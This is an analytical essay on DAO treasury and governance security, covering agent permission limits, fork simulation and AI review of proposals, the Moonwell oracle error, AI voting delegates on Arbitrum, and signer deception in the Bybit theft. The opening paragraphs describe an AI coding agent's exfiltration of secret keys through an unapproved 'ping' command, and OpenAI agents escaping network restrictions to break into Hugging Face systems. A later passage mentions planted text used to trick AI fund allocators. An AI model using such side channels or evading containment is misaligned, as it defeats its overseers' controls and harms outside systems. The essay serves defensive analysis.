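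A permitted function can also do more than its name suggests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which tests a network connection. Attackers used `ping` to leak secret keys. On a blockchain, a role that allowed Safe's MultiSend contract without checking the calls in each batch would have a similar weakness.

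More capable agents may be better at finding such holes. The paper addresses this objection by discussing an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations, escaped their network restrictions and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. They reached the wider internet through a shared service they had access to for downloading software packages. The paper attributes this to controls that left an indirect route open, and argues that it doesn't show containment is impossible. That is fair, but the DAO still has to find every indirect route before the agent does, which is hard. It is easier if the role allows one function on one token contract than if it allows trading across a dozen protocols.

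### Limits that drift upwards

Signers who receive too many requests above the cap can reduce their workload by raising the cap. Lido, for example, proposed a tenfold increase in one team's monthly spending limit. An expiry date on the agent's permission forces someone to decide whether the agent still needs it, though renewal can become routine.

A limit on the size of each step still allows large changes over time, because repeated small steps compound. A setting that can rise by 3 per cent every three days can rise by 34 per cent in 30 days and more than double in 90. If a value would be dangerous no matter how slowly the setting reached it, the contract also needs an absolute maximum.

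### Limits that block urgent repairs

The rule that stops an agent from making a harmful change can also stop it from making a necessary one. Limited to 3 per cent a step, the CAPO agent would have needed at least three updates over six days to reach the right snapshot rate. When the automatic steps would take too long, Chaos Labs now plans to pass the change to the risk stewards or to governance, so people would have to be available to act.

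Some urgent powers are safe to automate because they can only take permissions away. For example, MetaMask has a restriction that lets an agent only revoke token approvals. Such an agent could cancel a suspicious standing approval at 3 am without waiting for a signer. If it were wrong, it might interrupt a legitimate payment, but it couldn't spend anything.

After the March error, the stewards cut Aave's borrowing limit for wstETH to 1 token in each of the two affected markets without waiting for a vote. Restoring the old limits of 180,000 and 70,000 tokens took longer. The governance proposal to restore them, ACI and Chaos Labs' *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026), is dated 14 March, four days after the stewards corrected the price.

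## The case for checking by simulation and AI review

A spending limit stops payment (a) without anyone reading it, but it can't be used to check whether the new price source in proposal (b) works. That requires finding out which prices the lending market would use after the change. Supporters of simulation would do this by making the change on a private copy of the blockchain before anyone signs or votes.

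The argument for these checks starts from how badly people read calldata. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 33 documented attacks on DAO governance since 2016. They judge that a mismatch between a proposal's description and its payload played a central part in 26 of them, with losses of about $201 million. In one case, at a DAO called Pepe Cash, the description closely copied an earlier, legitimate proposal and listed a payment of 4.026 trillion tokens to a marketing wallet whose address began with 0x9c44. The payload was a single `transfer` of about 12.6 trillion tokens to an address beginning with 0xfd63, which the proposer controlled. The proposal passed even though the calldata showed both the amount and the recipient.

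Software can decode that call instantly, and it makes the same checks on the fortieth request of the day as on the first. Cai and colleagues also have a language model compare each proposal with its description five times, which takes about nine seconds and costs eight cents per proposal. The example agent's 40 daily requests would cost $3.20 and take about six minutes plus simulation time, compared with 20 hours for three signers.

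### Decode, run, list, assert

A decoder uses a contract's published source code to turn calldata into function names and values. It must also decode calls contained in other calls, as when a DAO on Ethereum sends instructions to another network. In one example from ChainSecurity's *A Compound Proposal Decoder* (2025), Tally's website displayed the instructions for Arbitrum as one long unreadable string. ChainSecurity, a security firm, released a free tool that decodes them.

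The next step is to run the calls on a fork, a private copy of the blockchain's state at a particular block. The tester can move the fork's clock forward and act as any account without having its key. A quick test skips the vote and simulates the calls as if the timelock were making them, but this can give the wrong result. In February 2026, Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) explained to voters why its simulation was failing. Compound's Governor records each call just before the timelock makes it. The simulation had skipped the Governor, so the record was missing and the call failed, but the real proposal executed. An earlier Compound proposal on Tally had included the same explanation. Voters who keep seeing a false alarm will probably learn to ignore it.

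Cai and colleagues avoid this by running the whole process. Their software finds addresses that voted on the DAO's past proposals and forks the chain one block after the new proposal was submitted. It then casts votes from those addresses, moves the clock past the voting period and the timelock, and executes the payload. This worked for 332 of 358 active DAOs and for 9,098 of 10,190 executed proposals. The failures came from calls that reverted, price data unavailable on the fork, and unusual voting rules.

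The software then lists everything that changed. Somebody still has to say which changes are acceptable, and an assertion does this in a form that a computer can test: it is a condition that must hold after the payload has run. For the example DAO, the assertions might be:

| What can change | Payment (a) | Proposal (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Token balances | The multisig loses exactly 250,000 USDC, the contractor gains the same amount, and no other token balance changes | No token balance changes |
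| Standing approvals | None added or raised | None added or raised |
| Ownership and roles | Same signers, threshold, modules and guard | Same owners and role holders on the market and the timelock |
| Code | The multisig runs the same code | The market runs the same code |
| Settings | Only the nonce changes | Only the price source changes |

These conditions catch tricks that a reader could miss. If an attacker used the multisig's refund fields to take most of the remaining USDC, the balance would fall by far more than 250,000, so the test would fail even if nobody had looked at those fields.

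### Seatbelt reports

Several large DAOs already publish simulations of their proposals. Uniswap Labs' *Adding a “Seatbelt” to Secure Governance Proposals* (2022) introduced a free simulation tool built with the development firm ScopeLift. The tool followed the discovery of a minor bug in an upgrade to the governance contract of Uniswap, a trading protocol. The first version looked for new proposals every hour, listed the addresses and stored values that each one touched, and checked that the source code of the contracts involved was public.

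Tally's *Seatbelt for governance*, which carries a warning that it may be out of date, describes a fuller version for Uniswap, Compound and ENS. Every few hours, the tool simulates active proposals using Tenderly, a commercial service, and scans the affected contracts' source code for known kinds of flaws. Tally says the tool found Compound transactions that would have failed, in time for the proposers to fix them. According to Tally's update on Uniswap's forum, each Uniswap proposal on Tally's site has had a "Security Report" tab since 21 June 2025. BGD, a development firm, released a version for Aave that also explains some Aave-specific changes.

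Cai and colleagues point out that the proposer supplies the optional simulation previews Tally has shown, so a voter can't be sure that a preview was made from the payload that will execute. Anyone can run the simulation with Seatbelt on their own computer and compare the results.

A general report can describe (b) accurately and still not help much, because it would list one stored address changing into another, which is what the proposal promised. To learn that the new address supplies bad prices, a reviewer has to request a price from the lending market after the change, which a general tool would not normally do. People who know the protocol have to write assertions like that. ENS has its proposals tested separately. When karlo offered the DAO a review of each proposal's calls and permissions in *Technical Proposal Review for ENS Executable Treasury and Governance Actions*, one of the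 DAO's security providers replied that every proposal already went through tests.

### Comparing the description with the payload

Simulation produces a list of effects, which somebody has to compare with the proposal's description. Researchers tried to automate this comparison before they used large language models for it. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) split each description into sentences, extracted an action, a target and a value from those about code, and then looked for conflicts with the functions in the payload.

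Cai and colleagues give a language model the description and the list of simulated actions. For each action, the model must quote the words in the description that justify it, and an action without such words counts as undisclosed. This finds many more mismatches than asking once whether the description and the actions match overall. A lenient reader could still accept a payload that hands over ownership of a contract when the description says only that "management responsibilities may be adjusted as needed". For transfers of money or control, the software therefore requires the description to name an address, an amount or a specific operation.

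Some differences between a proposal's description and its payload still need judgement. The Compound Foundation's proposal called its change a 48-month extension and gave the new expiry date, 28 February 2030, which matches the number in the payload. But the extension is 48 months only if counted from the month of the proposal, and about 41 months if counted from the old expiry date in September 2026. A strict reviewer would flag this, but it is sensible to let it go because the description gives the exact date.

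Cai and colleagues ran their software on more than 10,000 executed proposals and identified 69 that they consider clearly malicious. The projects concerned have confirmed nine of the 69. Disclosure was careless in another 475, and voters had approved all of these proposals.

By its developer's account, Aave has gone furthest in using AI for this work. Aave Labs' *Introducing Aave Checkpoint* describes an AI reviewer that has examined every Aave proposal since March 2026. It compares each parameter with the specification the DAO approved, reads the Seatbelt output, and runs more than 60 specialised agents to look for flaws. At least two people must then verify the findings and sign off. The code isn't public, and the announcement gives no figures on errors caught or missed, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it works. Checkpoint reviews proposals, but the faulty wstETH update of 10 March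 came straight from a risk agent that needed no proposal.

### Software that can withhold a signature

A warning only helps if someone acts on it, so some products give the reviewing software a signing key. This automated co-signer simulates each transaction in the multisig's queue and signs only those that pass. The Safe Watch Agent works this way, according to its maker, Gnosis.

Giving the co-signer an ordinary key doesn't give it a veto. If the example DAO added it as a sixth signer and kept the threshold at three, any three of the five people could still approve a payment that the co-signer had flagged. Two people and the software could also approve a payment together, which previously required three people. The co-signer couldn't block a payment on its own by submitting a rejection either, because a rejection in Safe is another transaction with the same nonce and also needs three signatures.

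The DAO could give the co-signer a real veto by installing a guard that requires the co-signer's approval as well as three human signatures. Then a fault at the provider, or a false alarm about the monthly salaries, would stop the DAO from paying anyone. The guard would also block its own removal, because that requires a multisig transaction. The DAO would need an override that is too slow to be useful to a thief, such as letting all five signers bypass the guard after two days.

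### Moonwell's missing multiplication

Moonwell is a lending protocol on Base and Optimism, two networks built on Ethereum. One of the tokens it accepts as collateral is cbETH, the exchange Coinbase's version of staked ETH. Because staking rewards accumulate in the token, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH in February 2026. Its price in dollars is therefore a product of two numbers:

```
correct:   1.12 ETH per cbETH × about 1,964 dollars per ETH ≈ 2,200 dollars
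deployed:  1.12
```

Proposal MIP-X43 placed a new contract between each Moonwell market and its price source so that Moonwell could collect some of the profit traders make by reacting to price updates. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, as quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the cbETH contract used only the exchange rate with ETH and left out ETH's dollar price, so the market used 1.12 as cbETH's price in dollars.

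According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the proposal executed at 6:01 pm UTC on 15 February, and automated traders started liquidating borrowers in the same block. For example, a borrower might have held 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, against a $10,000 loan. At the false price the collateral was worth $11.20, so a trader could repay about $11 of the loan and take all 10 cbETH. The borrower would still owe nearly $9,989, with no collateral left. Across the protocol, traders seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, which would have cost them about $1,230 at the false price.

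Other people used the error to borrow cbETH with little collateral, since the market priced cbETH as nearly worthless. This probably explains why unpaid loans of cbETH made up $1.03 million of Moonwell's $1.78 million in bad debt.

Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, cut the cbETH borrowing limit to almost zero within four minutes. This stopped new borrowing, which is why Cryptonewz (2026) describes an error that lasted only minutes. But correcting the price required a vote and a timelock, which took five days in total, and liquidations continued in the meantime.

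Borrowers lost more than the amount of the bad debt. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026), an article produced with AI assistance, reports that a compensation plan put borrowers' losses at $2.68 million across 181 accounts. This exceeds the value of 1,096 cbETH at the plan's price of $2,200 each, probably because the plan counted liquidations up to 18 February and the earlier figure did not. It would be wrong to add the $2.68 million to the bad debt, because borrowers keep whatever they never repay. The plan, which needed the DAO's approval, offered about $310,000 immediately and the rest from up to a year of future revenue.

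### How much of this was the AI's fault

The code reached the DAO through pull request 578, a set of changes that a Moonwell developer submitted for review with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the loss to faulty code that Claude co-authored.

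The evidence for that is weaker than the title suggests. Rekt, whose author is anonymous, concludes that the AI made the error, but its own list of Claude's contributions doesn't establish this. The list consists of small repairs and a test, and doesn't include the price formula. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his view, saying that even senior developers could have made the same mistake and criticising the project for not testing thoroughly enough.

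His later view fits the facts better. After Claude's involvement, GitHub's AI reviewer Copilot left four comments on the changes, human reviewers looked at them, and then 99.1 per cent voted in favour. None of them caught the error. This is a strong argument for simulation, because everyone had read the proposal or had the chance to, but apparently nobody had executed it and looked at the price.

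An AI reviewer that compared the description with the payload would probably have passed the proposal too, because the description said the proposal would install new price contracts, and it did.

### The assertion that would have failed

Moonwell did have a test. According to Rekt, one of Claude's contributions was a check that the price was greater than zero, meant to catch negative prices. Mikko Ohtamaa of the trading firm Trading Strategy said that what was missing was a test of whether the price made sense. In a simulation, that takes one more line:

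```
existing test:  price > 0
                1.12 > 0                              passes

missing test:   |price − reference| ≤ 5% of reference
                |1.12 − 2,200| = 2,198.88 > 110       fails
```

A tester could have used the market's own cbETH price from just before the payload ran as the reference, because MIP-X43 was supposed to change who profits from price updates without changing the prices themselves. The error was present from the first block and didn't depend on market conditions, so any simulation with this assertion would have caught it at any point before execution.

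A 5 per cent tolerance would have caught Moonwell's error, which was 99.95 per cent, but not Aave's in March, when the wstETH price was wrong by about 2.85 per cent. Aave's error was still large enough for traders to liquidate about 10,938 wstETH, according to Value the Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*. A 1 per cent tolerance would have caught both errors, but it would also raise more false alarms when two reliable sources update at different times.

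The example DAO can add an assertion about what it actually wants to prevent. For proposal (b), the price tests would be:

```
for each token the market accepts:
    |price from new source − reference| ≤ 1% of reference

for each borrower:
    if solvent before the change, then solvent after it
```

A source with eight decimal places instead of 18 would fail both tests, because the market would value the collateral at almost nothing. A source that doubles the price of a token that people use only as collateral would fail only the first test, because no borrower would become insolvent. If people have also borrowed that token, their debts would double too, and the source might also fail the second test. The second test is still worth having, because a price error below 1 per cent could make a heavily indebted borrower insolvent.

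If the DAO is replacing the old price source because it no longer trusts it, the tester has to check the new price against a third source. A correct new price could also make some borrowers insolvent if the old one had been too high. The failed test would then be accurate, and the voters would have to decide whether to warn those borrowers before switching sources.

### What a simulation can miss

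The tested payload may do something different ten days later. Cai and colleagues give the example of a payment whose amount depends on the price at execution. Moving a fork's clock forward doesn't help, because nobody publishes new prices on the fork. After a jump of ten days, the latest price there is ten days old, and a market that checks the age of prices may reject it. For (b), somebody could also replace the code behind the new price source after the test.

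Effects on other networks are easy to overlook. OpenZeppelin (2023), reviewing a system that sends governance decisions from Ethereum to the Polygon network, noted that a failure on Polygon would not be visible on Ethereum. A simulation of Ethereum alone stops at the outgoing message. The software from Cai and colleagues simulates only Ethereum. MIP-X43 changed markets on Base and Optimism, so the software would not have shown the false price.

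A hostile contract may appear safe only while it is being tested. A simulator has to fill in details such as the block number and the address that collects the block's fees. If it fills in that address with zeros, which a real block would not normally have, the contract can detect the simulation and send the money to the right place, then send it elsewhere when the transaction runs on the real blockchain.

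A tester can act as any account on a fork, which can also make a simulation falsely reassuring. A test that sent some tokens back from Wintermute's unusable address on Optimism would have succeeded, because the fork doesn't require a key or a multisig's code. A simulated return payment therefore can't replace a real one. Simulating payment (a) wouldn't expose a forged invoice either, since the result would show the "contractor" receiving exactly 250,000 USDC.

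Most importantly, a test covers only what its author thought to check. Moonwell's tests checked for negative prices and passed. Ohtamaa points out that Claude can write tests, and he gave it the same pull request afterwards. But he told Claude that one of the price addresses was wrong and asked which one. A correct answer wouldn't show that Claude would have raised the problem unprompted, and a model that overlooks an error while writing code may well overlook it again while writing the tests. The general reliability of AI reviewers has to be measured.

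### Testing again, and testing on chain

To address the timing problem, supporters propose running the simulation again just before execution. For (b), that would catch a change in the price source's code during the ten-day wait. In a multisig, the last signer can rerun it before signing. After a vote, though, any account may be able to execute the proposal as soon as the timelock ends, so the guardian needs to run the final simulation early enough to cancel the proposal.

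A better solution is to put the assertion into the payload. The example DAO could vote on two calls instead of one:

```
call 1:  market.setPriceSource(new source)
call 2:  priceCheck.requireClose(market, reference source, 1%)
```

The timelock makes both calls or neither. If the price is wrong at execution, the second call fails, and the change in the first never takes effect. This leaves no gap between the test and the action, and the contract can't behave differently for the test because the test runs on the real blockchain. If MIP-X43 had included such a call, it would have failed on 15 February and Moonwell's borrowers would have kept their collateral. The drawbacks are that (b) can't execute if the reference source is down, and that reviewers have one more contract to check.

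This protects the DAO only on the day of the change. In November 2025, three months before MIP-X43, one of Moonwell's existing price sources failed without a proposal triggering it, so simulating proposals could not have predicted the failure. The source priced one wrsETH, a token normally worth about as much as ETH, at about 1.65 million ETH. An attacker used the error within 30 seconds and left Moonwell with almost $3.7 million of bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

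To stop it, the market would have to check each price before using it and reject any outside a sensible range. Aave's CAPO does something like this by capping how fast certain prices can rise. But such a cap needs updating as the real price grows, and an update to CAPO caused Aave's liquidations in March. A DAO that adds a permanent check should simulate changes to the check as carefully as changes to the price source.

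## The dispute over AI systems that vote

A simulation can show the example DAO's voters which prices proposal (b) would produce, but they still have to decide whether they want the new price source. Most token holders never look at the simulation. An AI delegate could vote for them, and the Governor would count its votes like any others. People disagree about whose judgement those votes would express.

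### The argument from limited attention

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed giving people personal AI agents that vote for them. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he argues that a DAO may ask its members to evaluate thousands of proposals in many fields, while most people lack the time or expertise for even one. He objects to delegation, the usual remedy, because people who delegate lose any continuing influence and a small group of delegates gains power.

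Research on DAOs supports his diagnosis. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), delegation favours people who are already prominent or wealthy, and low turnout lets a minority decide. Xia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 370 Compound and Uniswap proposals, which found that as few as three to five voters could determine most results.

Buterin's agent would be a private language model trained on its user's writing to vote as the user would. He doesn't want AI to replace human governance. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* reports that he has also called it a "bad idea" to let an AI allocate funds, because applicants would plant text in their submissions to trick it. According to ForkLog, he prefers an open market of competing models, evaluated by a human jury, for allocating funds. These positions are consistent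 because someone who fools one personal agent gains one person's vote, not control of the treasury, though the difference shrinks if thousands of personal agents run on the same model.

Event Horizon, a project that runs voting pools for DAOs, sees "no inherent virtue in human action itself" as long as an agent picks what its user would have picked. It would rather have 1,000 agents that correctly predict their users' choices 95 per cent of the time than ten people voting for themselves.

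The arithmetic supports this if the agents' errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 members have one vote each, and 520 favour (b) while 480 oppose it. Ten members chosen at random would produce a majority in favour only about 43 per cent of the time. A thousand agents, each 95 per cent accurate, would cast 518 votes in favour on average and get the majority right about 99 per cent of the time. But they would make about 50 errors, and agents that run on one model may make the same error. If all 50 affected supporters of (b), the vote would be 470 to 530 and the proposal would fail. An accuracy of 95 per cent therefore isn't enough to show that the agents represent their users.

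### Whether an agent's vote is participation

A delegate called cp0x objected to Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a later proposal on Arbitrum's forum. The delegate wrote that AI can collect the arguments for and against a proposal, but that a person must decide, because a person takes responsibility for mistakes. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects that an AI agent interprets a member's values, whereas members who vote for themselves express those values directly. The project behind that article has designed a rival voting system but has not yet built it.

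Taken strictly, BeTrueCore's objection also applies to human delegates, whom most DAOs accept. The point about responsibility is stronger. A human delegate who votes badly can lose reputation and voting power. If an AI delegate votes badly, the DAO has to hold the AI's user or operator responsible, and may not know who that is.

Voting as the user would have voted is also difficult when the user never reads (b), because the user then has no opinion about it for the agent to copy. The agent has to predict what the user would have thought after reading it. For a yearly grant to a well-known team, the user's general views on spending may be enough. But nearly everyone who borrows from the lending market wants accurate prices, so a good vote on (b) depends on whether the new source works. The agent can't determine that from the user's values, so its vote expresses the model's judgement.

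### Event Horizon on Arbitrum

In September 2024 Arbitrum's DAO voted to delegate 7 million ARB from its treasury to a pool run by Event Horizon. The delegation was for one year, subject to renewal, according to Event Horizon's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*. To give small ARB holders a reason to take part, the pool let those who obtained two digital passes help direct its votes.

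Few people voted in Event Horizon's pool at first. Its mid-year report, *The mission*, gives an average of about 10 to 15 voters per proposal for the first six months. The original estimate was a few thousand, which Shreves puts at 2,625 in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. Event Horizon concluded that extra voting power didn't make up for the hours of reading. It began offering AI agents that users could set up in under two minutes by answering a few questions, and two weeks later it reported more than 150 of them. Shreves counts 80 to 90 AI votes per proposal, but this is probably an early figure, because later votes in the pool drew over 200 and then over 350.

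The number of AI agents voting may not reflect the number of people behind them. SEEDGov, a group of delegates, noted that Event Horizon mentioned 187 active agents when only 18 individuals had voted in December, and asked who controlled the agents. Shortly before the change, somebody had used fake accounts to manipulate a vote with a turnout of about 30. The pool cast all 7 million of its ARB for whichever option led, so 16 votes out of 30 could direct them all.

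Event Horizon responded by tracking internet addresses, monitoring users' chats with their agents, and freezing groups of agents that looked suspicious. This makes fraud harder, but it also lets the operator decide which votes count. Event Horizon acknowledged this centralisation and defended it by arguing that no user had paid for the voting power.

Sinkas, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, challenged the arrangement in May 2025 on behalf of L2BEAT, one of Arbitrum's delegates. L2BEAT thought agent voting was a good approach but pointed out that the DAO had never approved it. The DAO could keep the delegation at 7 million ARB, cut it to 100,000, or end it. The cut won the most votes, and the signers who held the tokens began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update in the same thread. Event Horizon supported the cut, and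 its pool voted for it with 189 of 218 votes.

The vote is weak evidence that delegates opposed AI voting itself. Most delegates who explained their votes in Sinkas's thread objected to the unapproved change of purpose, and many wanted the experiment to continue on a small scale. But one who wanted to end it argued that AI should never replace collective human reasoning.

Shreves also blames the unapproved change, but writes that the delegation's expiry around September 2025 effectively ended the initiative. The forum thread shows that the DAO made the cut about three months earlier. The pool also kept voting, with 378 votes recorded in Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] AIP* (2025), a page on a quorum proposal from October. In spring 2026 the pool took up Entropy's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026). Votes inside the pool don't establish how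 much ARB it still controlled.

Event Horizon's experiment also differed from Buterin's proposal because its agents directed the DAO's own tokens. A personal agent would vote with tokens that its user owns or that others have delegated to the user. The DAO could take back its 7 million ARB, but it has no similar way to stop members from letting software use their votes.

### Plans for AI delegates elsewhere

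The blockchain NEAR planned to move from AI assistants to AI delegates and eventually to an "AI CEO". Shreves dates the launch of its governance system, House of Stake, to late 2025, although the NEAR announcement cited for it is from March 2026. Newly created NEAR tokens, equal to 0.5 per cent of the supply each year, fund the system. Shreves calls House of Stake a live experiment in introducing AI gradually but reports no votes by AI delegates there, so the evidence so far is only of a plan. Ballandies and colleagues say that agents on another network, UOMI, already vote on behalf of token holders under rules set on chain.

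*QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) proposes a similar path in three stages. In the first, people score each option against weighted criteria such as cost and security. In the second, AI agents do the scoring and people make the final decision. In the third, the agents decide. A DAO could use the second stage to find out how often people overrule the agents before giving the agents any votes.

### How well an AI voter matched real decisions

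Capponi and colleagues tested an AI voting agent on 3,383 past proposals from Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so newer models might do better. It was given each proposal's text and forum discussion, the votes and how they had built up, the results of similar proposals, and changes in the token's price and the protocol's deposits up to three days before and after the vote.

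The agent's choice matched the final result 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average person who had voted at least five times. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter. But the gap depends on how one averages the human voters' results. If each type of proposal is weighted by its number of proposals, human agreement is about 88 per cent, calculated from the study's figures. In another of the study's comparisons, the agent leads by only 91.2 to 90.8 per cent.

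The agent also had prices from after the vote, which a real voter would lack. It had the vote count too, and someone who waits until the last hour and copies the leading option will match nearly every result without judging anything. Its instructions were to make an independent choice and treat the count as one data point, but it may still have followed the count.

To measure the effect of hindsight in the inputs, Capponi and colleagues ran the agent again using only information available when each proposal began, including the proposer's reputation and similar past proposals. The agent changed its choice on 134 proposals, but agreement fell only from 92.45 to 91.68 per cent. Hindsight in the inputs therefore explains little of the agreement. Some results could still have been in the model's training data, because DAO votes are public.

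The base rate is a bigger problem. A voter who always votes For matches the result exactly as often as proposals pass, so if 92.5 per cent of proposals pass, that voter does as well as the agent without reading anything. The study doesn't give the share that passed. The closest it comes is this breakdown:

| Type of vote | Proposals | People's agreement | Agent's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
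| Binary, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Multiple choice, change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Multiple choice, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The breakdown is by "decision type". If "no change" means that voters rejected the proposal, then 86.5 per cent of the binary proposals passed, and someone who always voted For would have matched that share of the results. The agent matched 94.3 per cent. It would then have a real advantage of about eight points, because it opposed about 254 of the 398 rejected proposals. It would also have supported the other 144, more than a third, even though it could see the votes.

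According to a note under the table, however, "change" describes what a proposal asks for. If so, the share of proposals that passed is unknown, and a voter who always chose For might have scored higher than the agent. Future studies could settle this by reporting agreement separately for proposals that passed and those that failed. Jansen and Verdot cite another study in which an AI's recommendations matched past decisions about 97 per cent of the time, and that figure needs the same comparison.

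The agent did much worse on close votes. Among 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60 per cent of the voting power, it matched the result 54.2 per cent of the time. It matched 58.1 per cent of the 118 binary ones, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few proposals. On these close votes, the agent's choices agreed with 66.8 per cent of individual voters on average but only 45.3 per cent of the voting power. This gives some support to the hope that AI voters would side with ordinary members over large holders.

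An agent can match the majority and still vote badly. One that always matched the result would have approved Moonwell's MIP-X43 and the malicious proposals that Cai and colleagues found. Capponi and colleagues also found that, on binary proposals, the token's price rose after 46 to 52 per cent of the decisions the agent supported and 46 to 48 per cent of those the voters adopted. They take this as a sign of sound economic judgement, but the agent and the voters mostly chose the same options, so the figures were almost bound to be similar. A few days of price movement also can't show whether a decision was good for the DAO.

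### Do similar agents vote alike?

Event Horizon counts the lack of differences between agents among the greatest limitations of AI voting today. It found that different instructions produce only subtle differences in reasoning, and that larger ones require further training of the model. Four votes in its pool give some idea of the result:

| Question | Votes for the leading option | Share |
|---|---|---|
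| Cut the pool's own delegation | 189 of 218 | 86.7% |
| Set Arbitrum's quorum for constitutional votes at 4.5% | 199 of 219 | 90.9% |
| Adopt a new way to calculate the quorum | 254 of 378 | 67.2% |
| Elect members of Arbitrum's council | 152 of 385 | 39.5% |

The lopsided vote on the 4.5 per cent quorum, recorded by Goverland, does not by itself show herding, because people produce lopsided results too. In the proposals that Capponi and colleagues studied, the winning option had 94 per cent of the voting power on average. Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) shows that the pool split its votes among six candidates in the council election, which is some evidence against herding. None of these totals separates the agents' own choices from votes that users dictated. A better test would be to give the same proposal to agents whose users want opposite things and count how often their votes differ.

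If agents share errors, a DAO can limit their combined power. In the model that Xia and colleagues use, AI agents may hold at most a fixed fraction of all voting power. No current DAO enforces such a cap, and doing so would be hard because a contract can't detect whether a person or a program controls an address. A DAO can more easily limit how many of its own tokens it delegates to agents. In the thread under *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, daveytea of the AI company x23.ai suggested dividing Arbitrum's delegation among competing providers and comparing their performance. This would reduce shared errors only if the providers used different models.

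### Reviewing a vote before it counts

A token holder can check an AI delegate's vote before it takes effect, but the deadline depends on where the delegate votes. On Snapshot, a voter can replace a vote until voting closes, but in OpenZeppelin's standard Governor the first vote is final. The holder can't undo that vote by withdrawing the delegation either, because the Governor sets everyone's voting power when voting opens.

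For an on-chain vote, the holder therefore has to override the agent before it votes. In the seven-day vote on (b), the agent could publish its intended vote by the end of day four and cast it at the end of day six unless the holder objects, leaving the last day to retry if the transaction fails. Event Horizon lets users preview and change their agent's vote. Its pool also holds an internal vote before voting in the DAO, and the signers who held its ARB could veto the result. After the fake accounts appeared, Event Horizon planned to extend the signers' veto window to 22 hours after the internal vote closed. A holder who doesn't check the agent's vote during such a window accepts it without review.

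A published rationale speeds up review if it contains facts that other people can check, unlike "the new source will improve reliability." A useful rationale for (b) would identify the exact payload, give the number of decimal places the new source uses, and report how far its prices differed from the old ones in a simulation. Jansen and Verdot's scoring system would also show which criterion decided the vote. Reviewers should still verify the facts themselves. Event Horizon's agents wrote a rationale for every vote, but at the time of the mid-term report, only the agent's own user could read it on the platform.

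Before giving an agent any voting power, a holder can run a trial in which the agent records its choices without casting them. The agent should commit to each choice before it sees the vote count, and the holder should decide separately. Even if the two agree on all of 20 proposals, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting Event Horizon's figure of 95 per cent accuracy would take 59 matches in a row. The holder should also count results separately for the proposals they opposed. If a holder supports 19 out of 20 proposals, an agent that always votes For would match them 95 per cent of the time but vote wrongly on every proposal they opposed.

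Event Horizon planned to ask users after votes whether their agents had represented them, and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Continued use is an unreliable sign, because users who have forgotten about their agents also leave them running.

A DAO can also tell its AI delegates to stay out of certain votes. Event Horizon proposed that its pool would always abstain when a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. But in a standard Governor, abstentions count towards the quorum, so a delegate that is supposed to have no influence has to avoid voting at all. Suppose the quorum is 4 per cent, and 2.5 per cent of the example DAO's tokens vote for (b) and 0.5 per cent vote against, so the proposal fails. If an AI delegate with 2 per cent of the tokens abstains, the count towards the quorum rises from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent and (b) passes.

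It is also hard to predict whether a vote will be close, since other people can vote after the agent. A rule based on the payload is easier to apply. The DAO could bar its AI delegates from voting on payloads that move more than 100,000 USDC, change a price source, upgrade code or hand over a role. The delegates would then have no vote on (b).

Finally, the mandate can expire. Arbitrum's DAO acted before the one-year limit on Event Horizon's delegation ran out, because L2BEAT objected, although Shreves credits the limit with forcing the DAO to make a conscious choice. If nobody had objected, a voting system that the DAO hadn't approved would have kept 7 million ARB for several more months. A mandate should therefore also end when the operator changes how the votes are made, including by replacing the underlying model. For a personal agent, six months might be a reasonable term, with renewal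 only after the holder has reviewed its votes.

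## Do signers know what they are signing?

If a DAO keeps its AI delegates out of votes on price sources, upgrades and large payments, people make those decisions. Their approval protects the treasury only if they know what they are approving. In the attacks on Bybit in 2025 and Drift in 2026, the attackers got approvals from legitimate signers, and investigators haven't reported a stolen signing key in either case.

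### What Bybit's signers saw

The exchange Bybit kept ETH in a Safe multisig that needed at least three signatures. On 21 February 2025, its signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The transaction they signed replaced the multisig's code, which let the attackers empty it. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ETH. The FBI (2025) put it at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korea.

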